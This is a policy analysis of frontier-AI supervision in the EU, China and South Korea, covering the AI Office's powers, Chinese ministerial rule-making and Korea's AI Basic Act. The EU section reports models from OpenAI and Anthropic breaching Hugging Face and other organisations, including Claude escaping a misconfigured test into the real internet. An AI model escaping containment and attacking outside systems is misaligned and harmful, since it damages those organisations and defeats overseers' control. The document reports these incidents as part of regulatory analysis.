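In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, but it also expanded the AI Office's powers. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the office exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office already had powers over these systems under the original Act, but they were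 not exclusive. The second is systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

| Subject | Supervisor since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems built on the same company's model, such as ChatGPT | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |
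| Other AI systems | National authorities |

The exceptions in the second row cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities still supervise all of these, even if the same company built both the model and the product.

The Commission sought a broader remit for the office in its November 2025 omnibus proposal. Member states then narrowed that remit but strengthened the office's enforcement powers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers in the governments' text to those in competition law. Under the final version, inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can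 charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

These new powers apply to the AI systems in the table's second and third rows. For models, the office still depends on the AI Act's separate chapter on model supervision, which lets it obtain documents and access the model but gives it no comparable right to search a developer's premises. Inspectors could therefore enter OpenAI's European premises to investigate ChatGPT, but might not be able to do so for an unreleased research model. This distinction may matter less than it appears to, because the largest American developers do most of their training outside the EU.

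A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's exclusive power can still ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. The office must also warn the relevant national authority before taking a product off that country's market.

### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer for Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

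Since 2 August the office has been able to compel developers to cooperate. Christoph describes its powers as a series of steps. The office can demand documents, and it evaluates the model if these aren't enough or if the scientific panel raises an alert. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint experts, with access through a programming interface or even to the source code. The last step is an order to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer can avoid some of this by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

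The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies these limits to intentional or negligent breaches, including failures to answer information requests properly. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The larger set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the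 office. The other set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

By then the Commission had a more urgent concern, the break-ins by models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet from a test and broken into three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a testing partner, Irregular, had set up the environment wrongly, giving Claude a real internet connection in what was supposed to be a simulation.

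According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday. Bloomberg's sources place the questions about the incidents in October. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that these didn't give the Commission a full picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

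That is a serious weakness in a system built on self-reporting, because a company can't report an incident it never noticed, even if it could be fined for hiding one.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' answers. Formal proceedings would not mean a fine was near. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others fairly quickly after it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, but Christoph notes that none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year.

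### Does the law cover a model still in testing?

The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to what happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI had not released at least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers conclude that such a model is outside the Act until the company offers it to customers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

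Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official who reads the Act differently. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, but the text supports it less clearly, because the exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, and a break-in by an escaped model doesn't easily count as that.

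Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents might show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. Including development would add very little if the duties began only at release. The notification deadline also suggests that they begin earlier, since it can fall before training has started. The Commission's 2025 guidelines likewise treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run.

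A company could answer that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition, and that the definition excludes research models. On that view, "development" might mean further work on a model already on sale, or on one that the company later releases. Both readings have some support in the text, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

The exemption helps a company less if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. The Commission therefore needs to know which models were involved in each incident, and Virkkunen said it had asked. She said it had also asked about the use of outside testers, which is required for the most capable models under any reading of the rules.

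If the companies' interpretation prevails, the EU's compute threshold will leave a large gap in oversight. A developer would tell the Commission early that a powerful model was coming, but the Commission could do little about how the developer handled it until release. Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before release.

### Staff and independence

In February 2024 the Commission planned to give the AI Office about 100 people, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*, which cites Politico. Twenty would come from elsewhere in the Commission, and the rest would be national experts and contract staff. But the office also writes guidance, promotes the use of AI and supervises many kinds of product, so only some of its staff examine frontier models. Christoph says the unit for models with systemic risk is small and the supply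 of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission says the office prepared for this in the year before August by setting up the "structures and competencies" it needed to use its powers, and that it was already holding technical talks with developers. The Commission also points to the 60-member scientific panel and to its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

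Outside experts can help with a hard evaluation, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff who read incident reports every day and know the companies well. The omnibus gave the office much more to supervise. It also now requires that the office receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the office still has to secure the funding each year.

More money would do less to answer the objection about independence. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also proposes laws, promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission might therefore hesitate to open a case against OpenAI for fear of tariffs, or might be tempted to open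 one to gain leverage in trade talks. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

The Commission has some protection against pressure from governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. Companies can also challenge its fines before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them. But the court reviews decisions the Commission has made, so it would be much harder to challenge the Commission for quietly leaving a company alone. The scientific panel could make inaction more awkward for the Commission by issuing an alert, though the Commission picks the panel's members and decides how to respond.

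## How do China's ministries divide authority over AI models?

China has no single supervisor for frontier models comparable to the European Commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, comes closest. It drafts most of the binding rules and keeps the register that chatbots must join, but at least six other bodies have some authority over AI companies. None of China's national AI rules appears to use a training-compute threshold.

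### Who controls what

| Body | Main field | Part in AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Online content, data and algorithms | Drafts rules for public AI services, takes filings, penalises breaches |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry and telecoms | Co-signs CAC rules, works on industrial uses and standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Plans data centres and computing capacity, promotes the planned AI law |
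| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research policy and funding | Research ethics, export controls on AI technology |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing | Co-signs CAC rules, helps enforce data and privacy law |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Competition and product standards | Coordinates technical standards for AI |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade | Export controls on AI technology |

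The CAC took the lead because officials first worried about AI as a problem of online content. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the earliest binding rules to a 2017 backlash against news apps whose algorithms, rather than Party editors, chose what people read. The CAC then wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent promoted as a milder name for deepfakes.

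Those rules created the algorithm registry. A company files details of how it trained an algorithm and on which datasets, along with its own security assessment. Some companies had to make more than five filings for one app because each algorithm needed a separate filing. In early meetings, CAC officials knew so little about the technology that company staff had to explain it with metaphors. Officials have since gained much more experience. A history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counts 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

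The CAC's local offices can also punish companies. In June 2025 the Shanghai office announced action against three companies that had put AI services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called it the first publicly disclosed case of its kind.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) once had a larger role. It coordinated the national AI plan of 2017, but it did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. Its influence is greatest in research ethics. It drafted a policy on the subject in 2021, and the following year the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the final version. That gave the policy a much higher rank than a ministry could have given it.

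MIIT has some influence through a think tank it supervises, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose staff have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, in November 2026, but gives no reason.

### What triggers a developer's duties

Under the CAC's rules, a developer's duties depend mainly on whether the public uses its product. The registry covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the main generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. These rules would therefore cover a popular chatbot built on a small model, but not an enormous model that a company trained and used only internally.

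Some newer proposals base requirements on the number of users. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots* reports that a provider would need a security assessment once it had more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Mondaq's *China Issues Draft Rules On Interactive AI Services* notes that a provider in healthcare, finance or law would also have to satisfy that field's regulator.

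User numbers are a sensible trigger if the danger is harmful or politically unwelcome content, because more users means more people see it. They are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast between California, which requires companies to plan for a model that escapes human control or causes mass deaths, and China, whose rules concentrate on information control and data protection.

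The nearest thing to a compute threshold is in a draft of export controls. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). One entry would restrict exports of very large models' core technology, including weights and source code. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would cover models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

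A parameter count is only half of a compute estimate. Suppose a developer trains a 2-trillion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, the formula from earlier gives:

6 × (2×10¹²) × (4×10¹³) = 4.8×10²⁶ FLOP

If the model is sparse and uses only 50 billion parameters for each token, the result is 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, one-fortieth as much. The Chinese draft would treat the two models alike. The example model used throughout, with 500 billion parameters and 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, would fall below the parameter limit, though the draft might still cover it because of its ranking.

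The limit may also soon be outdated, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The draft exempts foreign customers who use a model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and it does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain. It would impose no requirements on a developer that kept its model in China.

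China's Ministry of Commerce justified its export controls partly by the need to keep AI under human control and out of the hands of people who might attack critical infrastructure. As in Washington, a trade ministry is using export law to address dangers that the country's other AI rules barely cover. It can't do so alone, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defines "important data".

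### The generative AI measures of 2023

The best-documented example of ministries agreeing on one text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft under its own name on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft required providers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and to ensure that model output was true and accurate, which nobody could promise for a model trained on text from millions of websites.

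Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes to the draft. Technology companies, above all Baidu, lobbied quietly. Baidu had released its chatbot to invited users only a month before the draft came out.

The Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) at an internal meeting on 23 May, according to their preamble. Six other bodies approved them: the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the education and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator. All seven issued the measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

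The final text was noticeably less strict. The law firm Cooley (2023) notes that it dropped a restriction on profiling users and a duty to verify their real identities. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), points to new language giving development and security equal importance. Instead of guaranteeing the accuracy of their data, providers now had to take effective measures to improve it, which is an achievable requirement. The Carnegie Endowment still considers the rules highly burdensome, but says that detailed standards from a technical committee linked to the CAC later clarified how to comply.

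### Did rival ministries soften the text?

The ministries have not published their comments on the draft, so outsiders have had to infer what each ministry wanted. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the NDRC was challenging the CAC's dominance, because the NDRC signed second and the order of signatures in China's bureaucracy partly reflects influence. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* also takes the prominence of the NDRC and MOST as a sign that the government wanted innovation.

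The order in which the ministries signed is weak evidence of their influence over AI, because the State Council normally lists them in that order. The order also puts the Ministry of Education ahead of the ministries for science, industry and policing, and it is hard to believe that the education ministry has more influence over AI than they do.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) signed the 2023 generative AI measures, though it had not signed the two earlier sets of rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This suggests that the NDRC influenced the text, because its job is economic growth and the revisions favoured growth. But the CAC might have softened the draft without any pressure from the NDRC, since scholars and companies wanted much the same changes and China's economy was weak that year. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan,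 Cai and Jin, 2023) attributes the revisions to public feedback.

Nor does the change from one author to seven show that the CAC lost a fight. It had worked this way before, as the dates in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) make clear:

| Rules | Draft, by the CAC alone | Final text | Signatories | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | 4 | 4 months |
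| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | 3 | 10 months |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 7 | 3 months |

Sheehan thinks the CAC adds other ministries at the end to win their support and their help with enforcement. The 2023 rules had the most signatories and took the least time, so involving more ministries did not obviously slow the CAC down. But ChatGPT had made those rules far more urgent than the others, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of urgency from the effect of adding ministries.

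### The AI law that keeps slipping

All of these rules rank below a statute. A national AI law could settle which body leads, and the government has been promising one since 2023.

| State Council plan | What it promised |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare a draft AI Law for the legislature |
| 2024 | The same |
| 2025 | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI", with no draft law listed |
| 2026 | Speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI |

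After the first two promises, Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) predicted that the draft would reach the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, that year. The government never published a draft. Legal scholars wrote their own, which would have required licences for activities on a "negative list" of riskier AI and only registration for the rest.

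In May 2025 the State Council left the draft law out of its plan. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, argued in the official newspaper *Legal Daily* that this did not mean the law had become less important. According to her article, which Geopolitechs translated, the government wanted to coordinate a general AI law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular uses. She added that projects often drop out of these plans and return. Rules on protecting children online did so repeatedly before the government adopted them.

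The Carnegie Endowment gives a more political reason for the delay. China felt it had fallen behind after ChatGPT, so it put off a general law and made small changes to existing rules while its companies caught up. Both explanations could be right, though an official newspaper would be more willing to print Zhang's. Neither involves a dispute over which ministry would be in charge. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that much of the bargaining over the law would take place between ministries, but there is no public evidence that this bargaining caused the delay.

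The law returned to the agenda in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In its May plan, the State Council also promised better legislation on computing power, data and algorithms, according to the National Law Review's translation. Zhang (2026), in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, reported the plan as China's first confirmation that it was drawing up a comprehensive law.

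The NDRC has since made similar promises to speed up the AI law, through its spokesman on 31 July and a senior official, Wang Ruomeng, on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Both the Justice Ministry and the NDRC have spoken about the law, so it is hard to tell from outside which is leading the drafting. The NDRC's involvement may give economic planners more say over it than they had over the CAC's rules.

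Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua, but the laws it passed that day dealt with other subjects, such as cross-border corruption and Antarctica. On 4 December, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) confirmed that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court has told judges how to apply existing laws to AI disputes. Under its September guidance, a company is normally liable only if it was at fault, and judges are to consider what precautions the company took.

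### New rules for frontier risks

Since 2025 the government has paid more attention to dangers other than forbidden content, but it has not made any one body responsible for them. In October 2025 the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Cao (2025), in *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, quotes the official explanation that AI had created new challenges online. The law's new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It contains no compute threshold and doesn't assign the monitoring to a particular ministry.

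China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment finds the association's claim of strong government support credible, but the association has no known power to make a developer hand over a model.

Wang went further at his November briefing, saying the planned rules would cover a model's whole life and everything from data to computing resources, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean report. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would regularly review how well the rules work and revise outdated provisions. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report on the same briefing, adds that companies would get a transition period and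 that each sector would have a space for supervised experiments.

This is the closest China has come to announcing the kind of duties that Europe and California attach to compute. In these accounts, Wang gave no threshold and did not say who would receive the incident reports. The CAC already runs a register and has inspectors. The NDRC knows where the large computing clusters are, which would matter more if the rules ever depended on training compute.

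The overlap is growing. In late November the National Data Administration, which the NDRC oversees, published draft rules on data for AI. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), the rules would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values. Regulating such content is mainly the CAC's responsibility. The draft would also let companies cite reasonable precautions as grounds for reduced liability, which could affect the penalties they face for breaching the CAC's rules.

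### How Beijing settles disputes

When a subject falls under more than one department, China's Legislation Law requires the departments either to ask the State Council to issue a regulation or to issue a joint rule. The generative AI measures are a joint rule. If two departments' rules contradict each other, the State Council decides between them.

A ministry that dislikes the text of a joint rule can withhold its signature, which gives it some leverage. The lead body then has to change the text, go ahead without that ministry or take the disagreement to a higher authority. Statutes go through more steps. The Justice Ministry handles legislation for the State Council and drafts some important bills itself, as one of its vice ministers explained in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. It collects other departments' objections and tries to reconcile them. If it can't, the State Council's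 leaders decide before the bill goes to the legislature.

The Communist Party has authority over this whole process. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its plan for the year, puts all lawmaking under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. The Party also has commissions for major policy fields, which bring senior leaders together across ministries. Two matter most for AI. The CAC is the office of one, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. MOST has been the office of the other, the Central Science and Technology Commission, since a reorganisation in 2023, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

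In principle, a commission can settle a dispute that ministries of equal rank cannot. But the CAC and MOST are linked to different commissions, so a dispute between them might move up to the commissions without being settled. Sheehan expected the new science commission to raise MOST's standing in AI policy but to spend most of its time on developing technology.

Many questions of jurisdiction are probably settled before anyone drafts a rule. In Sheehan's account, ministries compete to put their issues before the Central Committee, and the one that succeeds then writes the rules. In December 2020, for instance, a Party plan called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, issues the CAC had helped raise, and the CAC drafted both sets of rules. Xi sets the general direction and can overrule anyone, but as of 2023 Sheehan found no sign that he was managing AI rules in detail.

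Chinese ministries negotiate their authority over AI models in private. They publish a finished text with a list of signatures, so outsiders may not be able to tell a quick agreement from a bitter fight. In the United States, by contrast, when Commerce and the Treasury disagreed over chip exports, officials talked to reporters and BIS named the real authors in a press release. The secrecy in China makes it difficult to predict who will supervise frontier models under the AI law. The legislature could name the CAC, choose another body, or keep the present division and let the State Council assign the work later.

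## How did South Korea and Taiwan settle which ministry leads?

South Korea and Taiwan passed general AI laws almost exactly a year apart, and both legislatures put a science body in charge. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which also covers telecoms and the digital industry, enforces safety duties for developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) leads under a law that imposes no duties on companies.

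### South Korea's three-part test

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a presidential decree that fills in the details. Much of the Act is about helping the industry. The contents list published by KLRI (2026), the state's legislation research institute, includes articles on start-ups, data centres, AI clusters and support for small firms. Article 32 contains the safety duty for the most powerful models.

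The Act left the amount of compute to the decree. According to Eichen, a lawyer who analysed the rules for the privacy association IAPP, a model must meet three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations,
- it represents the state of the art, and
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

Some English accounts print the figure as operations per second, but Cooley (2026) confirms that it is a cumulative total.

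In South Korea, compute alone does not trigger the duties in Article 32, whereas in the EU, passing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer must rebut. The example run, at 1.2×10²⁶ operations, would meet South Korea's first condition, but the developer could still conclude that its model was not state of the art and that it therefore had no duties under Article 32.

The second condition also changes with the technology. If a company used 1.2×10²⁶ operations to train a model in 2029, when its rivals were using ten or twenty times as much, the model would probably fall outside the rule. This keeps the law from covering more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. It also makes the rule less predictable, because a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be state of the art.

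A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines by its use in areas such as healthcare, hiring, loans, transport and nuclear power. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system could fall into both categories and have to meet both sets of duties.

### What developers owe the ministry

A developer covered by Article 32 must run a risk management programme for the model's whole life and set up a system for responding to accidents. Eichen gives the details, many of which come from ministry guidelines. The people who assess risks must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After a serious safety incident, the developer must tell MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it, report on its initial response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days.

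The incident deadline is shorter than New York's or California's usual one, but MSIT may learn about the model late. The developer has three months after determining that the model meets the test to submit documents on its safety measures. If the 35-day example run starts on 1 July and the developer decides on the day it ends, 5 August, that the model qualifies, the documents are due in early November. The developer could easily have released the model by then. In the EU, the same developer would have had to notify the Commission before or during training.

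The duties normally fall on the company that trained the model, but another company can take them on by changing it substantially, for example by giving it a riskier use. Foreign developers are covered if their systems may affect users in South Korea. Those without a local address must appoint a representative there if they have more than 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, more than 10 billion won from AI services, or at least a million daily Korean users.

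MSIT can demand data, inspect companies and order them to correct breaches. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that a company pays a fine only if it ignores a corrective order, and that the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The example run costs more than 7,000 times as much, so a large developer would have little financial reason to comply, though it might well want to avoid a public dispute with the government.

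### Has any model met the test?

In January 2026 the government believed that no model in South Korea or anywhere else met all the conditions. It does not appear to have officially stated since then that one has.

That position was surprising even then, since Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3, released almost a year earlier, was above the compute threshold. MSIT may have distrusted outside estimates, or it may have thought that any model above the threshold failed one of the other conditions. The second explanation has become hard to accept since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because models like these seem to have the potential for widespread harm.

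The compute condition is harder to judge from outside, because developers rarely publish their totals. MSIT could ask them, but it promised not to investigate or impose penalties for at least the first year. So the ministry's belief that nobody is covered may partly reflect its decision not to investigate.

That grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and officials said they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. 경향신문's *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행* still described it in July as lasting "at least one year". The duties are already in force, and a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, writing in iNews24 (2026), warned companies in August that the government had postponed only the sanctions.

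MSIT has shown more interest in high-impact AI than in frontier models. In September an official told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) that the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hoped to finish in January, or by mid-2027 at the latest. Companies had submitted only about ten requests asking whether their AI counted as high-impact. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying South Korea was in no position to do so. Bae is responsible for both promoting and policing the industry, which probably helps explain the light enforcement.

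### How MSIT got the job

South Korean politicians had been proposing AI laws since 2020, according to the law firm 법무법인 화우 (Hwawoo). A bill from 2022 lapsed when parliament's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new parliament had introduced 19 bills by late November. Shin & Kim (2024), another law firm, counts five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, so support for a law crossed party lines.

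Parliament's science and communications committee, which oversaw both MSIT and the communications regulator, merged the 19 bills into one on 26 November 2024. The privacy and competition authorities answered to a second committee and the culture ministry to a third. A committee writing a law has reason to choose a body it already oversees, as in the US Congress, and this may have helped MSIT.

In early December, 박, a reporter for the Korean news site MyDaily, wrote that companies found the term "high-impact" in the merged bill too vague, doubted that watermarks on AI-generated content would work, and feared that different regulators would impose overlapping rules. 박 still expected a committee vote on 9 December and final passage the next day.

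Instead, parliament's Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 17 December, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea*, and the full parliament passed it on 26 December. The most likely reason for the 16-day delay is that President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December and parliament impeached him on 14 December.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described the Act as a law to promote AI and build trust in it. The ministry enforces the Act and must work with the other ministries concerned to draw up a national AI plan every three years.

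### What the other authorities kept

The Korea Communications Commission, the communications regulator, made the clearest rival claim. On 14 January 2025, a week before the government promulgated MSIT's law, it announced that it would write its own AI User Protection Act. According to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), the planned law would impose different duties on different types of AI. The commission also planned guidelines for generative AI and a website where users could report dangers.

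No such law appears to have passed. The commission's successor now has a narrower role, fighting crimes that involve AI, such as sexual deepfakes, false advertising and financial fraud. Shin & Kim report that in June 2026 it launched a council on these crimes made up of ten government bodies, including MSIT.

The privacy authority did not need a new AI law to keep its influence, because it already enforced the law on personal data. In July 2024 it published a guide to using publicly available personal information, which matters to any developer that collects training text from the web. Members of parliament have also proposed special rules on personal data for AI development, which KLRI has analysed. Later attempts to amend the Basic Act have tended to leave personal data under the existing law. A June 2026 bill, for example, would let developers use training data freely only if it isn't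 personal.

The culture ministry has issued guidance on copyright and generative AI, and the food and drug ministry has issued guidance on AI medical devices, according to *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Of these bodies, the competition authority seems to have been the least involved in the AI law. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, industry speakers complained that its proposed rules for online platforms could also hold back AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

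None of these bodies is known to have asked for control of the compute threshold. They wanted, or already had, power over AI's effects on users, personal data, authors and markets. MSIT therefore gained authority over the frontier rules with little opposition. Because the other bodies kept their existing powers, a developer selling a chatbot in South Korea may still deal with four or five regulators.

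### The decree and the presidential committee

MSIT wrote the decree. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it released a draft on 8 September 2025 after more than 70 consultations with other ministries, industry, academics and civil society. On the same day, it reported the draft to the new National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* described the approach as "minimum necessary regulation".

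The ministry had planned to open the draft for public comment in October but opened it on 12 November. Comments closed on 22 December, and two days later the ministry said it would keep the decree largely as drafted. According to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), it refused requests to suspend the duties but offered to suspend fines. This was a compromise with industry, parts of which had asked in February for a grace period of two or three years.

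The presidential committee's main job is to coordinate the ministries around a single plan. It doesn't collect developers' reports or impose fines. Its first big task was the national action plan for 2026 to 2028, which it published jointly with MSIT in February 2026. According to the plan's summary, the committee held about 100 meetings in three months to draft it. The committee also consulted a council of chief AI officers, which is led by the president's senior AI adviser and has one official of vice-minister rank from each ministry.

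In November 2026 the committee took up the ministries' competing laws. By 19 October members of parliament had introduced 477 AI-related bills since the new parliament opened in 2024, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* reports that the committee adopted common rules for writing or amending such laws, under which ministries must consider changing the Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The exception is defence and national security, which the Basic Act doesn't cover and for which the government plans separate legislation.

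The new rules strengthen MSIT because they make the law it administers the default place for AI regulation. They would also make it harder for another authority to revive something like the AI User Protection Act. But the rules apply only to legislation the government drafts. Members of parliament can still propose any bill, and they introduced nine to amend the Basic Act in the six weeks to early August.

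One of those bills, proposed by the conservative Kim Seong-won and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Its sponsors think the current law is too weak on such models. If it passed, the government could act on a frontier model's dangers without waiting for the developer to decide that the model met the three-part test.

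| Date | Step in South Korea | Cause of any delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First AI bills | None |
| May 2024 | Bill from 2022 lapses | Parliament's term ended |
| 26 November 2024 | Committee merges 19 bills | None |
| 26 December 2024 | Parliament passes the Act, 16 days later than expected | Probably the martial law crisis |
| 21 January 2025 | Government promulgates the Act | One-year preparation period, set by the Act |
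| 8 September 2025 | MSIT releases the draft decree | None reported |
| 12 November 2025 | Public comment opens, after an October target | Unknown |
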